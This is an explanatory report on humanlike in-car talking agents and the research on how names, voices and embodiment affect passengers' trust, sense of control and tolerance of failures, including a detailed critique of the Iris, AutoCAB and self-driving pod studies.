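# Humanlike talking agents in cars and their effect on passengers' trust, sense of control and tolerance of failures

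## Talking agents in automated cars and how trust in them is measured

A talking agent in an automated car is software that talks with the people inside, answers their questions, carries out requests and, in some designs, explains what the car is doing. Most agents have a name and a natural-sounding voice, and some also have a face, a personality or a small robotic body. Carmakers hope that these agents will put people at ease in a car that drives itself, and psychologists and engineers have run experiments for more than a decade to see whether they do. Some researchers attribute any gain in trust to the agent's human likeness, and others to the information it gives. Others warn that a likeable voice gives people a mistaken idea of what the car can do.

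Passengers in the Ojai, a purpose-built driverless taxi from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, can press an icon on the screen to talk to Gemini, the AI assistant made by Google, another Alphabet company. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) gives examples of requests, including setting the air conditioning to 65 degrees and asking about a monument outside. A separate system called the Waymo Driver steers and brakes, and Leggett (2026) reported that Gemini has no access to real-time driving data. If the taxi brakes hard and a passenger asks why, Gemini has no live record of the decision to consult.

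### The agent and the driving system

The driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the car. In most designs so far, it is separate from the agent. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, the computer scientist Hardin (2026) compares the simplest arrangement to a fellow passenger commenting on the driving, except that the agent's comments carry the authority of the car. The Chinese carmaker NIO develops the two under different names. At an event in Guangzhou on 25 November 2026, it unveiled NWM 3.0, the model behind its driver assistance, and NOMI Intelligence 4.0, the software behind its talking agent (Monika, 2026, *NIO unveils NWM 3.0, NOMI Intelligence 4.0 at NIO IN 2026*). Someone who tells a researcher "I trust the car" could mean the driving system, the agent or both.

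The risks of trusting an automated car depend on what the human has to do. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driving system steers and controls speed while the human watches the road throughout. At level 3, the human may look away under set conditions but must resume driving after a takeover request, which signals that the system is about to hand back control. People at levels 2 and 3 are supervising drivers. At level 4, the car drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without help. A level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. People in level 4 and 5 cars are passengers with no driving duty.

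Carmakers' labels can blur the line between driver assistance and automated driving. Mercedes-Benz calls its MB.Drive Assist Pro "Level 2++", a level that is not on the SAE scale. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, found the system impressive, partly because the driver can nudge the car through awkward spots that other systems would handle badly. It is still a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

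A supervising driver who trusts the car too much may be looking at a phone when the car needs help. A passenger in a driverless taxi does not have to supervise the car, so trust mostly affects whether they get in and stay in. Results from one group therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other. Some research on agents in cars studies neither group. In *Driving With Agents* (2022), for example, 116 licensed drivers drove a simulated car themselves while talking with an agent, and "trust" meant trust in an information system on the dashboard.

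### What makes an agent humanlike, and what is on sale

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, above all a mind that thinks and feels, to something that is not human. It happens in the person, so designers can only encourage it with cues, usually a name, a gender, a natural voice, a personality, a face whose expression changes, and a head, body or limbs. Phrasing is also a cue. "We are entering a tunnel" is conversational speech that uses the first person and suggests company, while "tunnel ahead" is informational speech that gives much the same information without the social framing.

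Embodiment means giving the agent a visible form. Designers choose how human the form looks and whether it is a physical object. *Driving With Agents* varied these two features independently. Two of its agents had only a head, and two had a head, body, arms and legs. In each pair, one agent appeared on a tablet and the other was a physical figure of about the same size on the dashboard. Among carmakers' agents, XPeng's XiaoP is a full-bodied character on a screen, and NIO's NOMI is a physical head.

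NOMI is a black ball with a screen that shows expressions. It turns on two axes, and NIO's *The History Behind NOMI* (2021) calls it "she" and a companion. The company has sold 800,000 of them since 2018, at about 5,000 yuan each, according to 爱范儿's *[大声]对话蔚来李斌* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of a press briefing with NIO's founder, William Li. At that briefing, Li described turning down an owner who wanted the screen to show the time, though the feature would have been trivial to build. NIO's president, Qin Lihong, explained that anyone who regards NOMI as a companion with feelings will regard the screen as its face, where a clock doesn't belong. The refusal suggests that NIO considers this human cue more important than a useful function.

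Earlier versions of NOMI relied mainly on predefined voice commands, while version 4.0 uses large AI models to work out what the user wants, choose among the car's functions and carry out a task in several steps. Monika reported that NIO had scheduled the regulatory filing of the first update for early December 2026, with other vehicle platforms to follow from the second quarter of 2027. NOMI units already in cars were still running the older software at the time of the announcement.

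Screen characters vary more in how human they look. MINI's Spike is a cartoon bulldog that its parent company, BMW Group, first showed at the 2023 Shanghai motor show (Kremser, *MINI presents Spike, the digital character for the new model family*). According to MINI's *DIGITAL EXPERIENCE* page, drivers can choose either Spike or a stylised picture of a MINI for the car's round display. With either image, the assistant handles navigation, calls, radio and temperature, and will chat or tell a joke. Spike doesn't look human, but a talking dog with a name invites people to credit it with a mind, so it counts as humanlike for this report.

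Mercedes-Benz lets the driver choose how human the assistant looks. The company's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026) lists three avatars: the Mercedes-Benz star, a humanlike figure that forms out of a cloud of stars, and an expressive face intended to create a stronger personal connection. Animations show whether the assistant is listening, speaking, processing or carrying out an action. Its short-term memory lets a user return to an earlier subject during the journey, and it passes each request to the most suitable of several AI agents. The underlying software differs by market. The long-wheelbase E-Class that went on sale in China on 2 November 2026 uses Doubao, an AI model from the Chinese company ByteDance, according to TechNode's *Mercedes-Benz brings Doubao AI and China-developed cockpit to updated E-Class* (2026).

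Tesla's Grok comes closest to a voice alone. When it arrived in American Teslas in summer 2025, it was mainly a chatbot for general questions, jokes and stories. Tesla has since added navigation and reminders, and the update it announced in July 2026 extended Grok to phone calls, music, climate control and the glovebox, according to IT之家's *特斯拉车载AI助手Grok将登陆全欧洲，并进入更多亚洲国家* (2026). Tesla also plans to connect Grok to its driving software so that a driver can ask the car to pull over or change lanes. In June 2026 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said this would happen in autumn at the earliest. The agent and the driving system would then no longer be neatly separate.

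For now, most of these agents adjust the cabin and answer questions. Hardin defines an anthropomorphic agent more narrowly, as one that is located in the cabin, appears as an avatar and can discuss the car's driving functions with the user. Grok does not meet this definition because it has no avatar. NOMI, Spike and the Mercedes assistant barely meet it, as Hardin acknowledges that they deal mostly with infotainment. Agents in laboratory studies often talk about the driving itself, for example by explaining why the car has slowed down, so findings about them may not apply well to agents that help passengers find coffee shops.

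### Trust, calibration and perceived control

Automation researchers commonly define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The vulnerability is important, and a volunteer in a simulator has much less of it than a passenger on a motorway. Because trust is an attitude, it can differ from reliance, which is a person's actual use of the system. An anxious passenger may take a robotaxi because the last train has gone, and a driver who trusts the car may still keep both hands on the wheel out of habit.

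*Driving With Agents* also distinguishes cognitive trust, a reasoned judgement that the information a system gives is credible, from affective trust, a feeling towards the system. The distinction is especially useful for humanlike agents because a friendly face could plausibly increase affective trust without changing cognitive trust. A questionnaire that adds the two together would show a rise in "trust" whether or not cognitive trust had changed.

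Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability. Over-trust is more trust than that reliability warrants. People who trust a good system too little will turn it off or refuse to ride in it. Higher trust is therefore an improvement only for people who trusted the car too little to begin with. Telling whether they did requires a measure of how well the car drives, but many experiments on talking agents measure only trust.

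Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens on the ride. This belief can be wrong. A passenger who chats with the agent about traffic may feel as much in charge as one whose request makes the taxi pull over, yet have no influence on the ride.

### Four things called forgiveness

When people say that passengers "forgive" a humanlike agent, or tolerate its failures, they may mean any of four things.

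The most obvious measure of how well people tolerate a failure is blame, meaning how much responsibility they assign and to whom. They may blame the agent, the driving system, the manufacturer, another road user or their own inattention, among others. A second measure is the level of trust after the failure, and a third is how far trust fell from its earlier level. Researchers call a small fall trust resilience. A fourth measure is willingness to ride again, which depends on price, convenience and the available alternatives as well as on trust.

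Passengers with a humanlike agent can trust it more after a failure than passengers with a plain voice do, even if their trust has fallen further. In an invented example, passengers with a humanlike agent rate their trust at 6 out of 7 before a failure and 4.5 after it, while passengers with a plain voice go from 4 to 3.5. Trust in the humanlike agent is still a full point higher, but it has dropped three times as much. A researcher who compares only the scores after the failure will conclude that human likeness protects trust, while one who compares only the drops will conclude that it makes disappointment worse. Part of the difference between the drops may be an artefact of the scale, since people who start lower have less room to fall.

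Blame can also diverge from the other measures. A passenger may hold a speeding van wholly responsible for a collision and still never want to sit in a driverless car again. Studies of trust repair, which test whether an apology or an explanation restores trust, need to measure trust before the failure, after it, and again after the repair. Without the second measurement, researchers can't tell whether an apology restored trust or the failure barely reduced it.

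The definition of failure also matters. A malfunction is a sudden fault in conditions that the driving system should be able to handle. A takeover request at the end of a mapped motorway is intended behaviour, although it may disappoint a driver who expected flawless automation. A misheard request is an error by the agent and does not indicate a fault in the driving system.

### How researchers measure trust

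Much research on automation uses the Jian questionnaire, which dates from 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements about "the system" from one to seven. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven are mostly favourable, for example that the system is reliable or has integrity. Because the wording is general, researchers can compare cars with aircraft or factory controls. But in a car with a talking agent, respondents have to decide for themselves which system the statements refer to. Words such as "deceptive" and "integrity" also fit a person better than a braking system. Giving the agent a name and a face might raise the score by making a word like "integrity" seem apt, even if the respondent's beliefs about the driving stay the same.

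The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving has six statements about one particular situation, such as a merge or a pedestrian crossing. Respondents rate whether they trusted the automation there, how risky the situation was, whether the car reacted appropriately, whether it made an unsafe judgement, whether they would have driven better, and whether the car drove well enough for them to do something else, such as read. Researchers can give the scale after each event to see where on the route trust changed. The statements are about driving, though, so they reveal little about what people think of the agent. Because one statement compares the car with the respondent's own driving, people who think highly of their own driving will rate the car lower for reasons that have little to do with the car.

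A single rating ("how much do you trust the car right now?") takes seconds, so an experimenter can repeat it many times in one drive. This is useful because trust tends to climb during trouble-free driving, drop after a fault and recover later, and one questionnaire at the end would miss those changes. However, the experimenter can't tell from a rating why trust changed, and repeated questions remind people that the experiment is about trust. People also tend to rate a computer more highly when that same computer asks the question, so ratings of an agent will probably be too high if the agent collects them itself.

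Physical reactions avoid some of these problems because they are hard to fake. Researchers record heart rate, or judge from video how strongly someone startles at a sudden event, and take a calm body as a sign of trust. But excitement and the effort of speaking raise heart rate just as fear does, which makes it hard to compare passengers who chat with an agent with passengers who sit in silence. A passenger who stays relaxed as the car approaches a hazard may trust the car to stop, but may also have missed the hazard while looking at the agent's face.

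Takeover behaviour is the most direct evidence of reliance. An experimenter might first let a driver learn what the system can handle, then have another car cut in sharply and record whether the driver grabs the wheel. Experimenters can also measure how quickly the driver responds to a takeover request and how long the driver looks away from the road beforehand. Drivers' behaviour in these tests does not always match what they said they expected of the car, so both are worth recording. A driver who grabs the wheel may be acting on reflex, and a slow response may reflect distraction or fatigue rather than trust. These measures also work only for drivers who are supervising the car. For passengers, the nearest equivalents are choices such as pressing a stop button, ending the ride early or declining the next one.

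### The hidden person behind the agent

Many agents in these experiments are played by a hidden person rather than run by working software, a method called Wizard of Oz. The "wizard" listens to the participant from another room and replies by choosing recorded lines, typing text for a synthetic voice to read out, or speaking in an artificial manner. In some studies a second hidden person drives the car. Participants believe the system is automated, and the experimenters usually tell them the truth afterwards.

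Having a hidden human operator, or "wizard", control the agent lets researchers test it years before anyone can build it and keep its behaviour steady from one participant to the next. However, participants are then responding to human intelligence with a machine's voice. The wizard understands a half-finished sentence, notices that a joke has failed and knows when to be quiet. The wizard often knows the route and the script too, so the agent can accurately announce that the car is slowing for a cyclist. A product whose agent has no connection to the driving system cannot do that reliably.

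Language models have closed much of this gap in conversation since the earlier experiments, and an assistant in a 2026 car can talk fluently. But a language model alone does not give the assistant information about what the driving system has detected or will do next. A study in which the agent is always right about the car is best read as an estimate of what an agent well connected to the driving system could achieve, and it probably overestimates what products now on sale can do.

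Hardin argues that Wizard of Oz studies in simulators have kept researchers from drawing accurate conclusions about the risk that passengers will feel deceived when they learn how little the agent knows about the driving. Participants in a typical study never learn this. Hardin would keep the method but use it to simulate agents with no, partial or full connection to the driving system. The experimenter would tell some participants during the drive which kind of agent they had, leave the others uninformed, and measure trust and perceived risk before and after the disclosure.

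## The case for a humanlike agent

One argument that human likeness earns trust is based on how people judge one another. Patients prefer a doctor who thinks about their case, and rush-hour passengers want a cab driver who pays attention. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars and tested it with a simulated car called Iris. Researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that a name and a voice make people trust a car. A separate argument is that people build relationships by talking, so a passenger who chats with a car may come to trust it much as they would an acquaintance.

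### From a voice to a competent driver

Waytz and colleagues argue that a name, a gender and a natural voice matter because they lead people to attribute a mind to the car, meaning the capacity to think rationally and feel consciously. They regard a humanlike face or body as superficial unless it has this effect. A mind implies foresight and self-control. People give others more credit for a success they planned than for one they achieved without thinking, because someone who plans appears to be in control of their actions. A car that seems to have foresight and self-control should likewise seem better at driving, so people who attribute a mind to it should trust it to drive.

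Trust in a person can rest on their good intentions, honesty, predictability or competence. Waytz and colleagues make a prediction only about trust based on competence. Their example is a robot designed to kill, which should seem more lethal and more sinister if it appears able to think and plan. A passenger therefore doesn't have to like a humanlike car to trust its driving.

If Nicholas Epley is right, the case for a humanlike agent doesn't depend on passengers believing, on reflection, that the car has a mind. In an interview with Nesterak, *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, he compared talking machines to chocolate shaped like a cockroach, which people won't eat even though they know it is chocolate. He said people likewise think of a satnav or a phone assistant as smart even though they know it is mindless machinery.

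Experiments outside cars provide good evidence that human cues lead people to attribute a mind to whatever displays them. Epley told Nesterak that people rate a speaker as more thoughtful and rational when they hear the speech than when they read it, and that these ratings correlated most strongly with variation in pitch. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026) cites several experiments in which a voice raised both anthropomorphism and trust compared with text alone. It also describes a test of two customer-service agents. One replied immediately and never referred to itself, while the other paused before replying and used "I" and "me". People attributed more human qualities to the slower agent and trusted it more, even though a delay makes a service less convenient. However, asking a chatbot about an order is much less risky than letting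 a car drive at motorway speed.

It is less certain that passengers who attribute a mind to the car will also think it competent. A mind that can plan can also get distracted, panic or lose its temper, and part of the appeal of automated driving is that software does none of these things. Someone who thinks of the car as a person might therefore trust it less. Whether a humanlike agent raises or lowers trust may depend on what it talks about. An agent that mentions a sharp bend in good time suggests foresight, while one that tells jokes may suggest a distracted driver.

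### Conversation as company

People talk to start and maintain relationships as well as to get things done. Small talk with a taxi driver conveys almost no information, yet it can make a stranger's car feel safer. Supporters of the social argument expect talking with an agent to reassure passengers in a similar way. The resulting trust would be more affective than cognitive.

People carry many of their conversational habits into the car. In *Steering the conversation*, Large, Clark and colleagues (2017) analysed how people in a driving simulator spoke to a digital assistant. The participants were polite to it, praised it, filled pauses and hedged their requests. They also used vague expressions that only a listener who shared their situation could interpret. People talk to each other this way, but it is weak evidence of a relationship with the assistant, since politeness is largely automatic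 and takes no effort.

In *Eliciting Conversation in Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2016), six people sat in a highly immersive simulator while a hidden experimenter improvised remarks for the car to speak in a synthetic voice. The researchers analysed the replies to work out which topics participants treated as appropriate for a car. Surprisingly, the unexpected and inappropriate remarks eventually increased trust and put people at ease. Useful information can't easily explain that result, because participants didn't think a car should make these remarks. But with only six participants and an improvised script, the study suggests the social argument more than it tests it.

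*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared an in-car agent built on ChatGPT with one that spoke pre-scripted lines. Average affective trust was significantly higher for the ChatGPT agent, at 3.77 compared with 2.63, while cognitive trust was almost the same, at 4.82 and 4.64. Drivers replied 53 times to the agent's empathic messages about events on the road, for example to say they were shocked but fine, and asked it to do something only 10 times.

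These results fit the social argument better than the argument about minds. If freer conversation had led drivers to attribute more of a mind to the agent, and so more competence, their cognitive trust should have risen too. The drivers were also rating the agent, so their warmth towards it may not extend to the system that steers and brakes the car.

Small talk may also help drivers stay alert. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested an agent based on a large language model with 40 people on a test track. The agent checked in with drivers to counter passive fatigue, the drowsiness that comes from having too little to do while the car drives itself. An agent could reduce this fatigue without increasing people's trust in the car.

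### The Iris experiment

Waytz and colleagues recruited 100 people with an average age of 26 and randomly assigned each to one of three simulated cars. Some drove a normal car. Others had a self-driving car that took over steering and speed when they pressed buttons on the wheel. The rest had the same self-driving car, but with the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice. Both self-driving groups sat at the wheel and turned on the automation themselves, so they were more like supervising drivers than passengers in a robotaxi.

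Comparing Iris with the plain self-driving car best isolates the effect of human cues. In the plain car, the experimenter followed a script that described the car's features, suggested when to use them and announced what was about to happen. Iris's recordings followed the same script with a few changes. Both groups therefore heard a human voice give much the same information, but for one group the voice seemed to belong to the car.

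After a course of about six minutes, participants answered eight questions about trust. These covered how safe they would feel if they owned such a car, how far they trusted it in light and heavy traffic, and whether they would give up control to it. On a second course, about six minutes along a rural highway, another vehicle pulled out in front of them and struck the right side of their car. The researchers had designed the crash to be practically unavoidable, and only one person, who was in a normal car, escaped it.

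The researchers also used the crash to measure trust, reasoning that people who trusted the car would stay calmer. They compared each person's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the impact with an earlier baseline, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers then averaged the eight answers and the two physical measures into an overall trust score.

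| Measure | Normal car | Plain self-driving car | Iris | Iris compared with the plain self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | Higher (d = 0.65) |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | Higher (d = 0.48) |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | No significant difference (p = .14) |
| Calm after the crash (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | Higher (d = 0.68) |
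| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | No significant difference (p = .55) |
| Blame for the vehicle | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | Lower (d = 0.44) |

All the scores except perceived mind are standardised, so zero is roughly the average across all participants. d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.48 is a moderate effect. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with Iris would show more overall trust than a randomly chosen person with the plain car about 63% of the time.

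The result for overall trust depends heavily on the crash. The two physical measures make up a fifth of the overall score but account for a little under half of Iris's lead over the plain car. On the questionnaire alone, the lead was not statistically significant. Iris may still have affected what people thought of the car. The published figures imply a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations in Iris's favour, and an experiment with roughly 33 people in each group would miss a real difference of that size more often than detect it.

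Staying calm in a crash may also not indicate trust. Someone who trusts a car to avoid accidents might be more startled than a sceptic when it gets hit. A familiar voice could also relax people without changing their opinion of the driving, which would support the social argument instead. The heart-rate and startle measures correlated at only 0.28, so they mostly measured different things. The researchers could at least rule out distraction as an explanation, because people in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time, with almost no difference between the two groups.

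The similar liking scores support Waytz and colleagues' argument. If Iris had simply charmed people, they should have liked it significantly more than the plain car, but they didn't. This fits the claim that a mind makes a machine seem more capable whether or not people like it.

The experiment cannot show which human cue was responsible, because Iris's name, gender and voice always came together. The voice also made the car appear to foresee events, whereas in the plain car the experimenter announced what was about to happen. A car with no name that gave the same warnings in a flat synthetic voice might have gained some of the same trust. Later experiments that vary an agent's style of speech or its embodiment separately can test this more directly.

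Iris was both the voice and the car, so participants had no reason to think that one system was talking to them while another was driving. Any mind they attributed to the voice, they also attributed to the driver. With NOMI, the robotic head in NIO's cars, or Gemini in a Waymo taxi, trust in the agent would have to carry over to a separate driving system. The Iris experiment did not test whether trust carries over in this way.

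### Blame for the crash

Waytz and colleagues expected people to blame Iris less because observers tend to credit the more competent of two people for a success and blame the less competent one for a failure. If a good driver and a careless one collide, most people will suspect the careless one. A car that seems thoughtful should likewise receive less blame when another driver causes a crash.

Participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company that developed it were for the crash. They then imagined the same crash in the real world and rated how strongly they felt the car should be destroyed and the engineer and the company punished. The average of these six ratings, used as the measure of blame, was lower for Iris than for the plain self-driving car. Part of the benefit of a friendly voice may therefore go to the manufacturer. General Motors helped to fund the research.

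People blamed both self-driving cars more than the normal car. Waytz and colleagues think this comparison is uninteresting, since a car with no control over its actions can hardly be responsible for them. Still, a name and a voice removed only part of the extra blame that automation attracted. Epley told Nesterak that people blamed their car less in the Iris condition than in the others, but they blamed the normal car least. He also said that people reported trusting Iris the most. Iris had the highest average for reported trust, but its lead over the plain self-driving car could easily be due to chance.

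The prediction about blame depends on whose fault the crash is. Waytz and colleagues wrote that they would have expected people to give a humanlike car more credit for avoiding the collision, had it been able to. By the same reasoning about minds, someone who could have foreseen a danger and failed to act usually deserves more blame. Their method could not produce a uniform crash that was the participants' own fault, so the experiment did not test how people judge a humanlike car that makes a serious mistake. Crash experiments since 2014 have taken up this question.

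The study also leaves open whether Iris kept people's trust after the crash. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, before anything had gone wrong. Their trust could have fallen a lot afterwards, even though they assigned less blame and were physically calmer.

### Does a perceived mind explain the trust?

Waytz and colleagues tested the reasoning behind their prediction with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a third. They examined whether the type of car affected trust by changing how much of a mind people perceived in it. The estimated effect through perceived mind was clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.55.

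The analysis supports the argument only if the ratings of mind measured something other than confidence in the car's driving. Participants rated the car's intelligence, its awareness of its surroundings, its ability to foresee events and its skill at planning a route. These abilities are signs of a mind in a person, but in a car they come close to a description of good driving, and any satnav can plan a route. Participants did not rate whether the car could feel boredom or embarrassment, or whether it cared about arriving. The trust questionnaire included a question about how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely. Someone who thinks a car anticipates hazards well will probably expect it to drive safely, whether or not they think it has a mind.

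Iris's script makes this overlap worse. Epley told Nesterak that the team had given the car instructions that conveyed foresight, as a satnav does when it announces a junction ahead. Participants heard the car announce what was coming and then rated its ability to anticipate events, so those who rated it highly may have been accurately reporting what they had just heard.

The mediation analysis is also hard to interpret because it covered all three cars. Waytz and colleagues coded the normal car as 0, the plain self-driving car as 1 and Iris as 2, which treats the cars as equally spaced in how humanlike they are. Perceived mind rose by 3.23 points from the normal car to the plain self-driving car, but by only 1.44 points from there to Iris. About two thirds of the increase in overall trust also came from the automation. The link between perceived mind and trust could therefore mostly reflect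 that people, unsurprisingly, think a self-driving car is better able to drive itself than a normal car. To find out whether the human cues worked through perceived mind, the researchers would need to analyse the two self-driving cars alone.

People also rated the car's mind and their trust in it at the same sitting, so trust could have influenced the mind ratings rather than the reverse. Someone who had enjoyed a smooth ride and already trusted the car might call it smart for that reason.

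The experiment gives reasonable evidence that a name, a gender and a voice together made people calmer and less inclined to blame the car. The evidence that they did so by making people perceive a mind is much weaker, because the questions did not clearly separate having a mind from driving well. The argument would have much stronger support if people with Iris also rated the car as more capable of feeling pride or regret, and if those ratings predicted trust after allowing for the car's perceived sensing and planning.

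### AutoCAB, a voice against a screen

The Human Factors Research Group at the University of Nottingham tested the idea on people who did not have to drive. In *‘Trust me – I’m AutoCAB’*, Antrobus, Burnett and Large (2018) put 23 people, 19 of them men, in a simulator presented as the "taxi of the future". Each person took two journeys of about seven minutes, one with each of two assistants, in an order that varied between participants. AutoCAB, played by a male actor over a video link, talked naturally. It offered news and music, helped with email and calendars, and dealt with problems on the journey. The other assistant gave matching help on a screen, and passengers answered it with short spoken commands such as "yes" or "more information".

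Participants could choose their assistant for a third journey, and 20 of the 23 chose AutoCAB. They also rated it as more useful and more satisfying. Their choice is more convincing evidence than their ratings, although they knew the ride would be short and take place in a laboratory.

The ratings of trust were much less favourable. Of the twelve statements on the Jian questionnaire, Antrobus and colleagues found a significant difference on only one, participants' confidence in the system, which averaged 5.5 with AutoCAB and 4.8 with the screen. This is not strong evidence, because if the assistants made no difference and the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be nearly one in two.

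Supporters of the mind-attribution argument can point out that it predicts a rise in confidence. Waytz and colleagues described the trust they studied as trust in competence, "akin to confidence", and made no prediction about integrity. But reliability is also a matter of competence, and its rating did not rise significantly.

Antrobus and colleagues suggest that participants saw the voice and the screen as two ways of using the same system. Everyone tried both within a short time, so they may have concluded that the information was equally trustworthy from either. This could explain why the Iris experiment did find a difference in overall trust, since each participant there experienced only one car. But it is a problem for the mind-attribution argument, because if a voice automatically made people perceive a more capable mind, knowing that the same system was behind both assistants should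 not have cancelled the effect so easily.

In interviews, one passenger said that the voice made it feel as if something was taking care of everything. Another wanted to be able to talk to the system in a breakdown and said that with only a screen "I would feel trapped in a box". That passenger also valued the feeling of being heard, and an actor was in fact listening. Some passengers said that free conversation with AutoCAB put them more at ease during a simulated sensor failure, which the researchers called a "trust challenge".

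Others had reservations about speech. One who chose the screen distrusted voice systems because of what they might record, and found AutoCAB's conversation "disingenuous", a way of treating the passenger as a data point. Another was introverted and didn't want to talk to people or machines, but said this had nothing to do with trust. A third said speech would be preferable when alone but perhaps not in company. A more humanlike agent could make the ride worse for passengers like these, and a talkative one might lower trust among people who worry about privacy.

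AutoCAB's advantage may also have come mostly from being easy to use, rather than from seeming human. Speech leaves passengers' eyes free, and natural language saves them from learning commands. Antrobus and colleagues suggest that confidence may have risen because passengers could get timely information about the system and question it easily. A plain-sounding voice that answered questions well might provide the same benefit.

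### The self-driving pod

Large, Harrington and colleagues followed their simulator work with a study in a real vehicle, *To Please in a Pod* (2019). Each of 34 people made three journeys around a test site in a self-driving pod, one with a conversational agent, one with a voice-command interface and one with a touchscreen. As in the simulator, a hidden person played the agent. All three interfaces gave equivalent information about the tasks, so any advantage of the agent could not be due to it telling passengers more.

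Passengers preferred the agent and gave it the highest ratings for trust. It also significantly increased their pleasure and their sense of control over the journey. The abstract reports this ranking but not the ratings, so it does not show how large the advantage was. Including a voice-command interface in the AutoCAB design is still valuable, because a conversational agent that outperforms it must offer more than the convenience of speaking. That extra benefit could be human likeness, but it could also be easier communication.

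The pod study is probably the best evidence that a conversational agent can improve a driverless ride, because its passengers were in a moving vehicle with no driver. *Lessons from Oz* (2019), the group's summary of its own hidden-operator studies, lists trust, acceptance, lower mental workload and less fatigue among the benefits of conversational interfaces. Hardin is worried about the gap between agents and driving systems, but still cites the pod study in 2026 when describing how agents can improve trust, enjoyment and the sense of control. Passengers reported feeling in control, but whether they could actually influence the ride is a separate question.

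The companion paper *It's small talk, jim, but not as we know it* (Large, Clark and colleagues, 2019) examined the conversations between the 34 passengers and the agent, UltraCab, to find out whether conversation alone could create trust. The themes in these conversations raised the question of whether passengers wanted an emotional connection or were mainly talking to get things done. The social argument depends on their wanting at least some emotional connection. If they mostly asked UltraCab for information and services, the agent may have won their trust more by being useful than by making small talk.

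Horizon's *Chatty Car* describes the group's later project, led by Burnett, to design a humanlike voice interface from existing data. Its stated concern is the "appropriate allocation of trust", especially when control passes between car and driver. This is a different goal from simply raising trust.

### Why "despite" does not measure forgiveness

Large, Harrington and colleagues reported that the agent did well "despite" the trust challenges they had built into the journeys. To conclude that passengers forgave the pod because the agent was humanlike, the researchers would also need comparable rides without challenges.

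To tell whether an agent makes passengers more forgiving, we need to know how much they trust it after uneventful rides as well as after rides with challenges. Suppose that after rides with challenges, passengers rate their trust at 5.5 with the agent and 4.5 with a touchscreen. If they would have given the same ratings after uneventful rides, the challenges had no effect and there was nothing to forgive. If they would have given 6.5 for the agent and 4.5 for the touchscreen, the challenges lowered trust by a full point with the agent and not at all with the touchscreen. If they would have given both 5.5, the challenges lowered trust only with the touchscreen, and this is the only case in which the agent made passengers more forgiving.

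Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving passengers rides with and without a challenge and comparing how much trust falls with each interface, or by measuring trust just before and after each challenge. They would also need to check that passengers noticed the challenge and regarded it as a fault. A passenger may see a pause as sensible caution even if the researchers consider it a worrying failure.

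*Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of AI and accessibility in automated vehicles, reports that conversation with a humanlike agent increases trust, pleasure and the feeling of control, which matches the pod study's results. It also makes the stronger claim that human likeness creates a more "forgiving" experience, in which passengers more readily accept problems with reliability and dependability. The review gives no source for this second claim.

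## The case that the agent's information matters more than its human likeness

When a driverless taxi brakes on a street that looks empty, the passenger wants to know whether the car has detected something or made a mistake. In an ordinary taxi, the passenger could tell from the driver's glance towards a cyclist. One view is that an agent builds trust mainly by replacing this lost information. On this view, passengers trust a car that tells them what it is doing and why, and they would trust it about as much if the explanation came from a flat voice or a screen. A name, a face or a friendly manner may make the agent more likeable, but it doesn't give passengers a better reason to trust the driving.

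Research on explanations offers some support for this view. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites evidence that people can understand and trust a car more when it explains why it is acting than when it only describes the action. *A Social Approach for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakravarthi Kumaran, Bechor and Erel, 2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment by Morra and colleagues that showed people what the car had sensed and planned, which a display can do without a name or a personality. This information strongly increased their trust, even though there was a lot of it to take in, and the extra trust made them more willing to try a real automated car.

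A car that explains itself might gain even more trust by doing so in a humanlike way, so these results don't show that human likeness is useless. Testing this requires changing the human cues without changing the information, or the other way round, which few experiments manage to do.

### Humanlike agents usually tell passengers more

Experiments on humanlike agents often have several confounds, which are other differences between the conditions that could also explain the result. The humanlike agent may speak while the alternative is a screen, or answer any question while the alternative accepts only a few commands. Hamid and colleagues cite a study in which adding speech to an automated car raised trust, usability and perceived human likeness together. Participants may have trusted the car more because it seemed human, or because they found it easier to use.

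Even a small change in phrasing can change the information a message gives. *Autonomous Driving with an Agent* (Lee, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2019) compared informational and conversational speech in a simulated level 5 car. In four of its eight pairs of messages, the two versions differed in information as well as phrasing.

| Event | Informational speech | Conversational speech | Information added |
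|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | "Tunnel ahead" | "We are entering a tunnel" | None |
| Roadworks | "Road construction ahead" | "We are slowing down because of road construction" | The car's action and the reason for it |
| Swerving car | "A car is swerving" | "I am sorry for the sudden slow down. A car swerved into traffic" | The car's action |
| Four-way stop | "This is a four-way stop intersection" | "We are waiting for other cars to go first" | The reason for the wait |

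The two tunnel messages differ only in style, but the conversational message about roadworks also explains the car's behaviour. If passengers trust the conversational agent more at the end of the drive, the cause could be its humanlike style or the added explanation.

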